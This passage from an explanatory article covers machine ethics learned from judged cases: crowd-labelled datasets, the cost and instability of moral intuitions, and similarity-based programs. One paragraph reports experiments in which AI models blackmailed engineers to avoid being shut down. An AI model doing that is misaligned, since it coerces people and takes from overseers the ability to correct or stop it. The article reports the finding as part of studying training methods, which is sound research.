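# The limits of teaching machines ethics from judged cases

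## What it means for a machine to learn ethics from cases

Case-based machine ethics is an approach to building computers and robots whose conduct people can accept. Designers give a machine a set of moral situations, each with a judgement attached, and the machine uses these to judge new situations. The approach is part of the wider field of machine ethics. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) distinguish this field, which concerns what machines themselves do, from the older study of what people do with computers.

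Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, programmed a robot that helps to look after elderly people. They gave an ethical principle to Nao, a humanoid robot from the French company Aldebaran Robotics. Anderson and Anderson (2010) call it the first robot to act on such a principle. Nao can find a patient who is due a medicine, bring it to her, talk with her and e-mail an overseer when necessary, according to Moral Machines' *Machine Ethics in Scientific American* (2010), a blog post on the Andersons' work. The overseer, typically a physician, tells the robot beforehand when the patient should take the drug, how much harm a missed dose could do, and how many hours would pass before that harm reached its worst.

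Suppose the patient refuses the medicine. The robot can accept her refusal, come back in an hour, or e-mail the physician. Accepting it respects a decision that is hers to make, but the missed dose may hurt her, and she may have misunderstood what the drug is for. To choose sensibly from past experience, the robot needs a record of earlier refusals and what the carer should have done in each, a description of today's refusal in the same terms, and a procedure for using the earlier cases to decide this one.

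### Cases, descriptions and methods

Every case-based system has a record of cases, called its case base. Each case has a judgement attached, called a verdict, such as "permissible", "wrong" or "better than the alternative".

Cases are described in two main ways. In hand-built systems, a case is a short list of features that somebody has decided are morally relevant, with a number for how strongly each is present. *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) gives an example from assisted driving, in which a driver keeps wandering in and out of his lane with no objects visible ahead, and the question is whether the car's automatic control should take over. The Andersons score both options on five duties: preventing a collision, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping within the speed limit, and preventing imminent harm to people.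 A positive number means that the option satisfies the duty, and a negative number means that it violates it. Taking control scores (1, 1, −1, 0, 0) and leaving the driver alone scores (1, −1, 1, 0, 0). Subtracting the second row from the first gives (0, 2, −2, 0, 0), and the verdict is that the car should take control.

The stored case consists only of that row of five numbers and its verdict. It leaves out whether it was raining or whether the driver had been up all night. The system treats two situations with the same row as identical, so the choice of features matters a great deal.

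The alternative is to leave the case in ordinary language, as in "A nurse tells a patient's daughter his diagnosis without asking him first." Text keeps far more of the situation, but nobody has marked which words matter morally, so the machine's method has to identify them.

The methods also fall into two groups, and a toy example shows the difference. Each refusal of medicine gets two scores from 0 to 2, one for the harm a missed dose would do and one for how well the patient understands her choice. The case base holds two refusals. A clear-headed patient turned down a painkiller (harm 0, understanding 2), and the verdict was to accept her decision. A confused patient turned down an antibiotic (harm 2, understanding 0), and the verdict was to tell the physician. A new patient, who fully understands her choice, refuses a blood-pressure tablet (harm 1, understanding 2).

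One method, case proximity, gives a new case the verdict of the nearest stored case. The distance between two cases is the sum of their differences. The new refusal is 1 away from the painkiller case and 1 + 2 = 3 away from the antibiotic case, so the machine follows the painkiller case and accepts the refusal.

The other method is induction, which means inferring a general rule from judged cases and then applying it. In the toy example, "tell the physician when the patient doesn't understand" and "tell the physician when a missed dose would do any harm" both fit the two stored cases. The robot would accept the new refusal under the first rule but send the e-mail under the second, and the stored cases give no reason to choose between them. More cases would narrow the choice, though how far depends on which cases are added.

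Programs that perform induction usually do it by training. A program starts with a rule that contains adjustable numbers, produces a verdict for each stored case, compares it with the recorded verdict, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the mismatch. It repeats this many times. A neural network is a program of this sort with a very large number of adjustable numbers arranged in layers. Its rule is spread across all of them, so nobody can read it directly. Other programs search among rules written in formal logic and finish with one that a person can read and dispute.

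A program that fits its training cases perfectly may have done little more than memorise them, so researchers keep some cases back for a held-out test. With 1,000 judged refusals, they might train the program on 800 and compare its verdicts on the remaining 200 with the recorded ones. If 180 match, the score is 90 per cent. The 200 usually come from the same source as the 800 (the same hospitals, say, and the same people writing them up), so the score applies to refusals of that kind.

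### Top-down and bottom-up

Wendell Wallach, Colin Allen and Iva Smit, who did much to shape the field in the 2000s, sort designs for moral machines by where the ethics comes from. In top-down design, as Allen and colleagues describe it, the programmer encodes an ethical theory in software, and the machine ranks its options by that theory. The theory might be utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, or a list of duties. Wallach (2007), a published lecture, classes the Ten Commandments and Isaac Asimov's laws for robots as top-down. In bottom-up design, the machine has goals or standards that it tries to meet or learn about, but these need not dictate how it works inside.

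Learning from cases is one bottom-up approach. Allen and colleagues also include genetic algorithms, which improve programs by varying them and keeping the better ones, and they consider whether a machine could acquire morality in stages, as a child does.

The line between top-down and bottom-up design is blurred in practice. In *Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025) associate fixed rules and calculations of consequences with top-down design and datasets of examples with bottom-up design, but concede that readers will disagree about which systems are bottom-up and which are hybrids. Before the Andersons' car has a single case, for example, somebody has decided that ethics is a matter of weighing duties. The cases determine only how the duties are weighed against each other, though they may also prompt the designers to add a duty or two. A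 case base made of text requires fewer such decisions in advance, but somebody still chose the situations and the permitted verdicts.

The top-down approach may be enough for a simple machine. Yale Scientific, a student magazine, discusses a robot caregiver with limited autonomy. Its designers can foresee that a patient might refuse her medication and program the robot's response directly. This becomes difficult when designers can't predict the situations the machine will face.

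### Why researchers turned to cases

Philosophers don't agree on which moral theory is correct, which is an obvious obstacle to encoding one in a machine. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, describe a cycle in which each theory meets a counterexample and each repair meets another. A theory that values only pleasure implies that a person ought to plug herself into a machine that supplies pleasant experiences for life. A strict theory of duty may imply that someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch ought not to stop and save the victim of a car crash. Nearly everyone rejects both conclusions because of how they judge the case itself. Cases are attractive as a starting point largely because people already use them in this way to test theories.

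If designers settle for a handful of principles that most people accept, those principles will conflict. Wallach regards such conflicts, and the question of which rule should take priority, as the notorious weakness of duty-based systems. Even a single rule can cause trouble. Muehlhauser and Helm point out that a machine ordered never to harm a human has no permitted move when every option, including doing nothing, harms somebody. Allen and colleagues add that moral principles sometimes recommend no action, and that some cannot be computed because the consequences of an act have no natural end.

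In 1930, the philosopher W. D. Ross proposed that people have several prima facie duties, each of which binds unless another duty outweighs it in the case at hand. His theory allows these duties to conflict but gives no formula for resolving the conflict. Its defenders say people can simply see which duty should prevail in a particular case. Anderson and Anderson reason that if people can see the answer in each case, a machine might infer the missing formula from enough of those answers.

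This works only if people agree on the answers, and the Andersons maintain that ethicists do agree on many cases. In one of their driving examples, a driver is far over the speed limit for no discernible reason, and the car should take control. In another, a driver is speeding with a passenger and has a hospital set as the destination, and the car should not intervene. People who disagree about utilitarianism would probably still accept both verdicts. The Andersons also expect more agreement about how machines should treat people than about how people should treat one another. But they add that machines should not make decisions where ethicists currently have no consensus, so their argument from agreement covers only the part of ethics on which ethicists agree.

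Learning from cases also has practical advantages. Nobody can list every pair of actions a machine might have to choose between and mark the better one, but a rule inferred from a modest number of cases covers the unlisted pairs, at least provisionally. And when someone challenges a decision, the designers of a system like the Andersons' can trace it to the clause of the rule that produced it and then to the judged cases behind that clause.

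Some philosophers, called particularists, hold that moral principles are at best rules of thumb and that each situation needs judging on its own. Their view fits the use of cases much better than it fits induction, because induction aims at the kind of general rule they distrust.

### From Good's proposal to language models

The idea of teaching a machine ethics by example is older than the field. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, set it out in 1982. He proposed giving a machine many examples of behaviour that people called ethical, along with examples of ethical discussion. From these it would "formulate one or more consistent general theories of ethics", detailed enough for it to deduce the probable consequences in "most realistic situations". Muehlhauser and Helm quote the proposal while arguing that the method is unsafe for a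 vastly powerful machine.

The systems researchers built in the 2000s were far smaller. Experts wrote up the cases by hand, and each system covered a narrow domain. SIROCCO, by Bruce McLaren, retrieved relevant precedents in engineering ethics. The Andersons' MedEthEx inferred a principle for handling patients who refuse treatment, and their later GenEth similarly inferred principles for whatever domain an ethicist chose. In 2005, Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki suggested instead that a household robot might do better to imitate the opinions of millions of people, gathered from the web, than to follow the rules of a few ethicists.

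Later work has mostly used judgements from the general public. Of the example-based works in Zhong and colleagues' survey, three drew on experts, the earliest from 1999, and nine surveyed the general public, all from 2018 or after. By then, researchers could hire people online to judge short written situations in bulk and train neural networks on the results. The best-known product of this period is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in 2021. Visitors typed in a situation and got back a verdict.

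Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, changed what a case base can be. Their makers first train these very large neural networks to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text, and then train them further on examples of the responses they want. The text used in the first stage includes many moral cases with verdicts of a sort, in advice columns, novels, court reports and online quarrels, though nobody assembled them as a case base.

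The second stage can include deliberately chosen dilemmas. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) starts from earlier experiments that placed models from across the industry in fictional dilemmas. The models sometimes behaved very badly, and some blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The page, published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a training set called "difficult advice". In each example, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting round oversight, and the model trains on a thoughtful reply. Each stored item is a piece of reasoned advice, whereas an older system would have stored a single word or a row of numbers.

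The replies also have to agree with a written statement of principle. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for the model, and Anthropic treats it as the final authority over the rest of the model's training. The method is a hybrid in Wallach, Allen and Smit's terms because it combines bottom-up learning from cases with top-down written principles.

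The care robot raises the questions that all these systems face. Suppose that its program has agreed with physicians on 190 of 200 held-out refusals, and that a new patient now turns down her tablet. Whether the program will judge her case well depends on how her refusal differs from the 200, and on whether it learned what the physicians were responding to or something that happened to accompany it. Another question is where the physicians' verdicts came from, and whether other physicians, or the patients, would have given the same ones. The severity of the errors also matters. Agreement of 95 per cent may well be good enough if the ten misses all concerned vitamin pills, but if one of them concerned insulin, the percentage is probably the wrong measure.

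## What a database of moral judgements costs and whose intuitions it records

A hospital could build a case base for its care robot in three ways, all of which researchers have tried. It could ask a few physicians and ethicists to agree on verdicts for a handful of refusals. It could have an engineer translate each of an ethics board's written decisions into a formal language. Or it could put thousands of short descriptions online and pay strangers to judge them, which would cost the least per case.

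### Experts, encoders and crowds

The Andersons' expert cases take little labour, since each is a single row of duty scores. McLaren's SIROCCO took its cases from the published opinions of an ethics board at the US National Society of Professional Engineers. The program couldn't read prose, so someone had to rewrite each opinion in a restricted vocabulary, recording who did what and in which order. The verdicts are well considered because the board had debated them. But each new case takes as much skilled work as the first, and the collection stayed in the hundreds.

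Crowds produced the large collections of moral judgements. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of short texts that online workers wrote and judged. *SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) used a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang et al., 2021) describes Delphi, a model trained on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which merges several earlier datasets, including ETHICS and Scruples. Visitors to the Moral Machine website (Awad et al., *Nature*, 2018) chose whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable accident.

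| Collection | Size | Who judged | What they judged | What the makers left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Over 130,000 examples | Paid workers in the US, Canada and Britain; Reddit voters for the long cases | Whether an act is clearly wrong, an excuse reasonable, a trait fitting, or one event more pleasant than another | Ambiguous dilemmas, divisive topics, cases with low agreement |
| Scruples | 626,714 judgements on 32,766 anecdotes, plus 10,000 pairs of actions | Reddit commenters; paid workers for the pairs | Who is in the wrong; which of two actions is less ethical | Deleted or very short posts; replies to other people's comments |
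| Commonsense Norm Bank | 1.7 million judgements | Mostly the crowds behind the earlier datasets | Whether an everyday act is good, acceptable, rude, wrong and so on | Largely whatever the earlier datasets lacked |
| Moral Machine | About 40 million decisions | Anyone who visited the site | Which of two groups should die | Any uncertainty about who would die |

The cases excluded from ETHICS do much to shape the dataset. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, first had to pass a qualification test. For the everyday cases, each then wrote one scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and a similar one in which the narrator does not. The researchers discouraged them from writing about subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment. Five other workers judged each scenario, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed. The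 same rule applied to the tasks on justice and duty, while for character traits all three judges had to agree.

The longer cases in ETHICS came from the same kind of Reddit forum that Scruples draws on. Hendrycks and colleagues kept a post only if it had at least 100 votes and 95 per cent of them agreed. They also removed highly political and sexual posts. Every case in the collection is meant to be judged as if circumstances were normal, so "I broke into a building" counts as wrong, although a firefighter might have a good reason to do it.

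Lourie and colleagues wanted the disagreements that ETHICS discarded, so they kept divided cases and recorded how many commenters gave each verdict. One poster had shut the door on an insurance salesman before he could speak, and all seven commenters who gave a verdict sided with the poster. Commenters disagreed about many other posts. The median post has eight verdicts, but the mean is about 19, so a minority of popular posts supplies a large share of the total.

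The two teams counted opinion on the forum differently. Hendrycks and colleagues added up readers' approving votes on comments that gave a clear verdict. Lourie and colleagues counted comments instead of votes, and only those that replied directly to the post, because they wanted more independent judgements, and a reader who approves a comment has just read somebody else's opinion.

ETHICS kept only cases on which people agreed, so the high agreement within it is not evidence of wider moral agreement. In its one cross-cultural check, ten workers in India judged each short test case, and their majority matched the stored verdict 93.9 per cent of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that idioms and misunderstandings caused many of the mismatches, and they may be right. But the check used cases already filtered for consensus, so it gives little idea of how far Indian and American workers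 would differ over a contested case such as a mercy killing.

The other groups of respondents are biased in their own ways. Reddit users choose which quarrels to read and comment on. Most Moral Machine visitors were young, male and college-educated. Their answers also differed between groups of countries, for example in how strongly they preferred to spare the young, and a single average over all visitors would hide these differences.

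### The price of a label

Published costs are hard to find. The information sheet for ETHICS answers a question about workers' pay by referring the reader to the main text, which gives no figure. The number of examples does allow a minimum estimate of the labour. The justice, duty and short everyday tasks contain about 62,000 examples, and five people judged each one again, which makes about 310,000 judgements. This total excludes judgements of examples that failed the filter and the work of writing any of the examples.

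Two studies of kidney transplants provide a rough price per judgement. In both, participants chose which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, paid participants $12 an hour. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, timed answers to a set of repeated comparisons, which averaged 8.5 seconds in the larger of their two experiments. At $12 an hour, an 8.5-second judgement costs a little under three cents.

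The actual cost is higher because much of the paid work is unusable. Of the 1,410 people who took part in Keswani and colleagues' study, 1,227 passed every attention check, and 404 of those completed the three sessions needed for the analysis. Writing the cases, recruiting the workers and checking the results also add to the cost.

A newer expense is checking that a person gave each answer. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, describe good human judgements as expensive, slow and hard to collect at scale. They cite other researchers' estimates of the share of crowd-platform responses that are fraudulent or machine-written, which range from 30 to 90 per cent. One of the studies they cite found that contamination of 3 to 7 per cent can be enough to distort a result. The workers behind ETHICS judged its cases in the spring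 of 2020, before chatbots were in common use. A team repeating the exercise now could record a language model's output instead of people's intuitions.

### A million combinations

Suppose the hospital describes each refusal by 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether the patient is in pain, whether she has refused before and whether her family objects. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. If three people judge each combination, taking a minute each, the work takes about 52,000 hours. One person working 1,800 hours a year would need 29 years. At $12 an hour, the wages come to roughly $629,000.

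A large company could pay that. But each extra yes-or-no feature doubles the cost, and 40 features give more than a trillion combinations. The number of possible comparisons between people grows even faster. In their first experiment, Boerstler and colleagues described each kidney patient by four features with three possible values each. That makes 3⁴ = 81 possible patients and 81 × 81 = 6,561 pairings. Their second experiment used five features with more values for each, which makes 5,760,000 pairings.

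Nobody collects judgements on all of these. Each participant answered 60 comparisons in a session, and the researchers inferred the rest by assuming that moral judgement has a certain structure. A common assumption is that every feature carries a fixed weight and that the weights add up. For patients A and B, the model is

log [P(choose A) / P(choose B)] = β₁(A₁ − B₁) + β₂(A₂ − B₂) + …

where A₁ and B₁ are the two patients' values on the first feature and β₁ is the weight that the participant gives it. Say a decade of extra life has a weight of 1 and a dependent child has a weight of 0.5. If A would gain one more decade than B but has one child fewer, the right-hand side is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The odds of choosing A are then e^0.5, or about 1.65 to 1, which is a probability of 62 per cent.

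With 20 features, this model has 20 weights to estimate, and a few hundred answers might be enough. Without assumptions like this model's, a learner can't infer anything about one combination of features from the verdict on another. After 1,000 judged combinations, the remaining 1,047,576 could have any verdicts and still be consistent with the data. So a learner can use fewer cases only by assuming something about how verdicts on different cases are related, and it will make mistakes wherever that assumption is false.

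The additive assumption fails when one feature changes how much another counts. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, a proposal from philosophers at Duke University and the University of Guelph, gives the example of a patient who needs a kidney and has five or ten dependent children. Many people see the children as a reason to give him the kidney, but if he has been convicted of child abuse, they may count for much less or for nothing. The model then needs an extra number for the pair "has children" and "convicted of child abuse". Twenty features form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. If every combination can have its own effect, the model again needs 1,048,576 numbers.

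Learning from written cases also takes a lot of data. A learner that starts from raw text has to consider every word, even the difference between "a" and "the", and *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* lists this need for data as a main drawback of the method. ETHICS avoids starting from raw text by relying on language models already trained on a great deal of it. Hendrycks and colleagues consider their 130,000 examples enough to test what such a model has learned about ethics, but too few to teach it ethics soundly. Whatever structure the model brings to the cases comes from its earlier training, and nobody chose that structure or can easily inspect it.

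### The argument from intuition

Researchers with more money could in principle collect more judgements. A separate objection, about what the judgements are worth, would apply to a database of any size.

1. The verdicts in a case base are moral intuitions.
2. Moral intuitions shift with wording, order and repetition, none of which makes an act right or wrong.
3. A system trained on the verdicts inherits the shifts.
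4. So a system's agreement with the database is not evidence that it judges rightly.

The first premise is true of most crowd data. In the larger kidney experiment, half of the answers to the repeated comparisons took six seconds or less, which leaves little time to reason from a principle. The premise is false of SIROCCO's cases, where a board gave its reasons. Some verdicts in ETHICS are workers' guesses about other people rather than their own moral judgements. A justification counts as "reasonable" if the worker can easily imagine an ordinary reasonable person offering it, and workers ranked events by how pleasant a typical American would find them.

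For the second premise, the best-known evidence on order comes from *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman. They gave professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities the same hypothetical cases in different orders. In one pair of cases, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander acts. In one version he can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one person, and in the other he can stop it by pushing a man into its path. People who read about the push first tended to judge the switch more severely, and the philosophers' judgements moved about as much as everyone else's. The order also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use principles to correct intuitions.

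In a follow-up published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether the philosophers had answered too fast. They made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other ways of describing the case, but this did not reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on the issue or said they already had a stable opinion about it.

These experiments used cases chosen because they were likely to produce a shift, so they don't show how large shifts are in general. McDonald, Graves and colleagues, in *Valence Framing Effects on Moral Judgments* (2021), pooled 146 experiments with nearly 50,000 participants. Each experiment described the same outcome positively to one group, for instance as lives saved, and negatively to another, as lives lost. The two groups' judgements differed on average by half a standard deviation, or by 0.22 standard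 deviations after correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results. If half the people approve of an act under one wording, the smaller difference means that roughly 59 per cent approve under the other.

Joanna Demaree-Cotton (2016) argues that the evidence should be judged by how many people's answers change. An effect can be real and statistically well supported even when most people give the same answer under both wordings, and on her reading of the studies, most people do. On the corrected figure, wording changes the answers of at least nine people in a hundred. The number may be higher if some people move in the opposite direction, but intuitions that vary this much could still be fairly reliable.

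### Asking the same person again

The kidney studies directly tested whether people repeat their judgements, and they come closest to the way people label cases for a machine. Boerstler and colleagues invited people to as many as ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the 60 comparisons appeared in every session, with the patients and features reordered so that participants would be less likely to recognise them. A person's stability on a comparison is the percentage of times they made their more frequent choice. Someone who picks the same patient eight times out of ten is 80 per cent stable.

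Stability was about 99 per cent on the three repeated comparisons with an obvious answer, and lower on the contested ones. In one contested comparison, patient A would gain 25 years of life and had two elderly dependents. Patient B would gain 20 years, had one dependent, had waited two years longer and could work 20 more hours a week after the operation. Participants chose A 63 per cent of the time, and their average stability was 86 per cent. According to the study's abstract, people changed their answers to contested cases 10–18 per cent of the time, though the study's tables support a narrower range of about 10 to 14 per cent.

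Someone who answered by tossing a coin on each of 20 occasions would score about 59 per cent, because one side nearly always comes up more often. Participants scored 86 per cent, so they were far from guessing. But only five of the 52 people analysed in the larger experiment were perfectly stable on all six comparisons.

Boerstler and colleagues then fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions over all possible pairings. In the larger experiment, two models of the same person agreed on about 80 per cent of pairings, and models of two different people agreed on about 73 per cent. The 80 per cent figure makes people look more inconsistent than they are, because a good part of the disagreement comes from estimating each model from 60 answers. When the researchers generated answers from a fixed artificial rule, models fitted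 to its sessions agreed on only 89 per cent of pairings.

Keswani and colleagues repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions. Participants departed from their usual answer 6–20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison, and more often when the features favoured different options. Boerstler and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2023 study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in which 8–20 per cent of participants changed their answers to sacrificial dilemmas like the trolley case.

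All the kidney participants were members of the public making choices with no consequences, over days rather than years. Transplant surgeons might be steadier. But people waver when their other answers suggest they rate the two patients about equally, and they hardly waver on clear cases. The second premise is therefore well supported for hard cases but weak for easy ones.

### What a trained system inherits

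The third premise conflates random changes with systematic ones. Suppose five workers all lean towards the same verdict, but each departs from it at random 14 per cent of the time. Three or more will depart from it in the same case only about 2 per cent of the time, so a majority vote removes most of the random variation, and training on many cases removes more.

Voting doesn't correct a shift in judgement that all the workers share. All five workers in ETHICS read the same text, so if its wording pushes people towards blame, it pushes all five. Researchers can deal with order effects by shuffling, as Hendrycks and colleagues did with the events that workers had to rank. To deal with wording effects, they would need several neutral descriptions of each case and separate workers for each description, and the cost would rise accordingly.

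A model trained on ETHICS to score how pleasant events are gave "My cup is half full" a score of 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" a score of −1.7. This looks like a human framing effect passed on to a machine. But when the researchers replaced the name Lauren with Ruth, a second ETHICS model's estimate that an act was clearly wrong fell from 55 to 46 per cent, and the workers probably felt no such difference. Some of a system's instability does not come from the human verdicts, so cleaning them up would not remove all of it.

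In the kidney data, wavering mainly made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained small neural networks on individual participants' answers and tested them on answers held out from training. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent weights both shifted over time than for people who were stable in both respects. Part of that error is unavoidable, since no model can match both answers when a person answers the same question in two ways. For the unstable group, error also tended to grow as the answers being predicted got further in time from the ones used in training, so a database can go out of date even when it describes a single person.

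### Agreement and being right

The argument's conclusion is too strong. A thermometer that is sometimes two degrees out still gives evidence about the temperature, and verdicts that are stable 99 per cent of the time could give evidence about right and wrong. Kilov and colleagues defend the use of human judgement on roughly these grounds. They argue that human agreement is the best proxy available, because nobody has a list of correct answers for ethics and people are generally competent at moral reasoning, particularly when a case is clear.

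That defence is weak because agreement is evidence of what is right only if the people who agree are tracking what is right, and the stability of their judgements can't establish that. In a society that took slavery for granted, a survey could have produced unanimous and perfectly repeatable verdicts, and a machine trained on them would have scored well on any held-out test. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* accepts that its own method has this limit, since a survey can show which features of a patient people think should decide who gets a kidney, but not which features really should.

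Some makers of these collections claim only to contribute to descriptive ethics, the study of what people in fact judge. Lourie and colleagues say this of Scruples, and Jiang and colleagues say it of Delphi. A system that predicts a community's verdicts can be useful and accurate without anyone assuming the community is right. But if the care robot e-mails the physician because most people would approve, it uses a description of opinion as a reason to act, and somebody has to defend that step.

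A sounder version of the argument would be that agreement with a database is good evidence of what its labellers think. Agreement would also be fair evidence of what is right when the case is clear and the labellers have no shared blind spot, but poor evidence of what is right in other cases.

### Adjusting principles and judgements to each other

Philosophers have long known that intuitions are fallible, and they usually respond with a method John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. A person starts with judgements about cases and looks for principles that explain them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, she gives up whichever she finds less credible on reflection, and she continues until her principles and judgements fit together. Suppose the hospital's physicians accept the principle that a patient who understands her choice may refuse any drug, but also judge that a nurse should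 override a clear-headed man who refuses insulin after a bereavement. They could drop the judgement or amend the principle to make an exception for temporary despair. If they amend it, they must review every case in the database in which a grieving patient refused treatment.

Jiang and colleagues cite Rawls in support of Delphi. In 1951, Rawls proposed working upwards from people's judgements about cases, and in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he added constraints that work downwards from principles. Applied to a case base, the combined method makes every verdict provisional. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi implements only the upward half and leaves the downward half for later.

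Even the first half fits only loosely. In 1951 Rawls asked for the considered judgements of competent people, made after careful inquiry into the facts and without a personal stake. He also required the judgements to be stable. Answers that are given in six seconds and change one time in seven would not have met these requirements.

Critics of reflective equilibrium object that a person who starts from prejudiced judgements may end with principles that are consistent but still prejudiced. Defenders of the method reply that she has nowhere else to start, and that new cases and rival theories give her a chance to notice the prejudice. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results add a practical worry, since the order of the cases also influenced the principles. A team using the method on a case base would do well to have several groups work through the cases in different orders and check whether they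 reach the same principles.

### Correcting for haste, ignorance and bias

Another reply is to estimate what people would say under better conditions. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* takes this idea from Thurgood Marshall, the US Supreme Court justice who argued in the 1970s that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. The proposal for allocating kidneys begins by asking the public and medical staff which features of a patient should and should not matter. The researchers edit the list and check it with new participants. Then they build pairs of patients in which the accepted features conflict, collect people's choices between them, and train a model on those choices.

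Researchers make the correction by varying what participants are shown. If some participants receive more medical information than others, the difference between their answers shows how much ignorance affected them. Giving three, six or nine features per patient shows when people become confused. Hiding a patient's race or religion stops it from influencing the choice directly, although a postcode may still hint at it. The resulting model is supposed to predict what a participant would say if she were informed, clear-headed and impartial, by standards she already accepts. A surgeon woken at three in the morning could check his first reaction against that prediction.

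The proposal's tests for ignorance and confusion are rough, as the team acknowledges, and some had not been tried. It is also hard to tell a confused participant from one who correctly sees that a feature matters less when combined with others. Haste looks like the least promising target. In the kidney data, answers that took at least nine seconds were no more stable than the rest, and on the contested comparisons people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice. Hard cases may take longer, so this doesn't prove that slowing people down is useless. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's forced delay is a better test, and it made no difference either.

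Deliberation does change answers, though. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study by several of the same researchers, some participants changed their minds about which features mattered while explaining their choices. Two revised their view of dependents as a factor when the interviewer asked for reasons. Another came to treat the hours a patient could work as a sign of their quality of life after the transplant. Others said they needed more information before they could decide.

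A change of this kind leaves the database with two verdicts from one person and no simple rule for choosing between them. Keswani and colleagues found that many participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. The later answers are better if participants were working out what they really cared about, but the earlier ones are better if they were getting tired. The choices alone look the same in both cases, and the researchers conclude that a machine also needs people's reasons to tell the difference.

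### Recording the spread of opinion

Scruples offers a more modest remedy. It records how many people took each side of a quarrel, rather than deciding who was right, and trains the system to predict the proportions. A single prediction of 50 per cent is ambiguous, because it could mean that opinion is likely to be evenly split or that everyone is likely to agree but the system can't predict on which side. Lourie and colleagues therefore changed the model's final step so that it gives a range of possible splits. A narrow range around one half indicates a controversial case, and a wide range indicates an uncertain prediction.

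A majority label hides how much people disagreed. The database would record an act as "wrong" whether three of five people judged it wrong or all five did, yet the care robot should probably treat a three-to-two split as a reason to ask a human.

Measuring how opinion divides takes more judgements than finding which side has the majority. The median case in Scruples has eight judges. If they split four to four, the share of the whole community on one side could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 84 per cent. With 100 judges, the margin is about ten points either way. A single round of judgements also can't distinguish disagreement between people from individuals wavering. A 60–40 split might mean two settled camps or many people who each lean slightly one way. To find out, researchers have to ask the same people again, which multiplies the number of judgements needed, and even an accurate measure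 of the split doesn't settle what the robot should do.

### Cheap labels and considered ones

At $12 an hour, $10,000 buys 833 hours of people's time, enough for about 353,000 answers at 8.5 seconds each, 50,000 at one minute, or 1,667 half-hour interviews, not counting the interviewers' pay. Quick answers would cover many more situations, but interviews would record people's reasons and identify at least some of those who change their minds when they have to explain themselves.

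The kidney studies suggest that a team could start with a cheap round of quick answers, then spend most of the remaining money on the comparisons that divide people. On clear comparisons, people gave the same answer 99 per cent of the time, so paying the same person to answer again adds very little. A single quick answer is least trustworthy on contested comparisons, but quick answers are good enough to identify them, because those are the ones on which people disagree. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* also recommends saving money by agreeing on the relevant features first and asking only about the conflicts that reveal most about how people weigh them. Its researchers also let participants choose to toss a coin between two patients, which identifies close calls without a second session.

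This plan would miss any case that everybody judges quickly, confidently and wrongly. Some of the expensive interviews should therefore cover cases that look easy, preferably with people from outside the original crowd.

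## Judging a new case by the most similar old ones

Even if every verdict in the hospital's case base is right, a robot that works by case proximity will judge a new patient's case according to which stored case counts as most similar. Researchers have built programs that measure similarity in quite different ways.

### Programs that compare cases

Truth-Teller, an early program from the University of Pittsburgh, compares dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. McLaren and Ashley (1995), in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, were inspired partly by a procedure from the medical ethicist Carson Strong. In Strong's procedure, a person with a moral problem identifies the principles and duties that bear on it, lists her options, and works out how problems of this type differ in morally relevant ways. For each option, she finds a paradigm, a clear case where that option would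 be justified. Then she asks which paradigm her problem most resembles. Truth-Teller does only the kind of comparison this last step needs. Given two dilemmas, it writes a short text on how they are alike and how they differ, and gives no verdict on either.

A person first encodes each dilemma by recording who might tell the truth, who would hear it, who else it would affect, and how these people are related, using a list of about 80 relationships. The entry also includes the possible actions and the reasons for each. Every reason falls under one of four headings: fairness, truthfulness, producing benefit or avoiding harm.

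In one example, the program compares two cases. Victor, a young lawyer, wonders whether to tell a client that he has never handled her kind of transaction. Terry, who coaches a children's baseball team, discovers mid-season that his star player is three months too old. The program starts by pairing reasons from the two cases. It matches the client's right to know about Victor's inexperience with the opposing teams' claim to a game played by the rules, because both concern fairness. Another of Terry's reasons, setting children an example of honesty, has no match in Victor's case.

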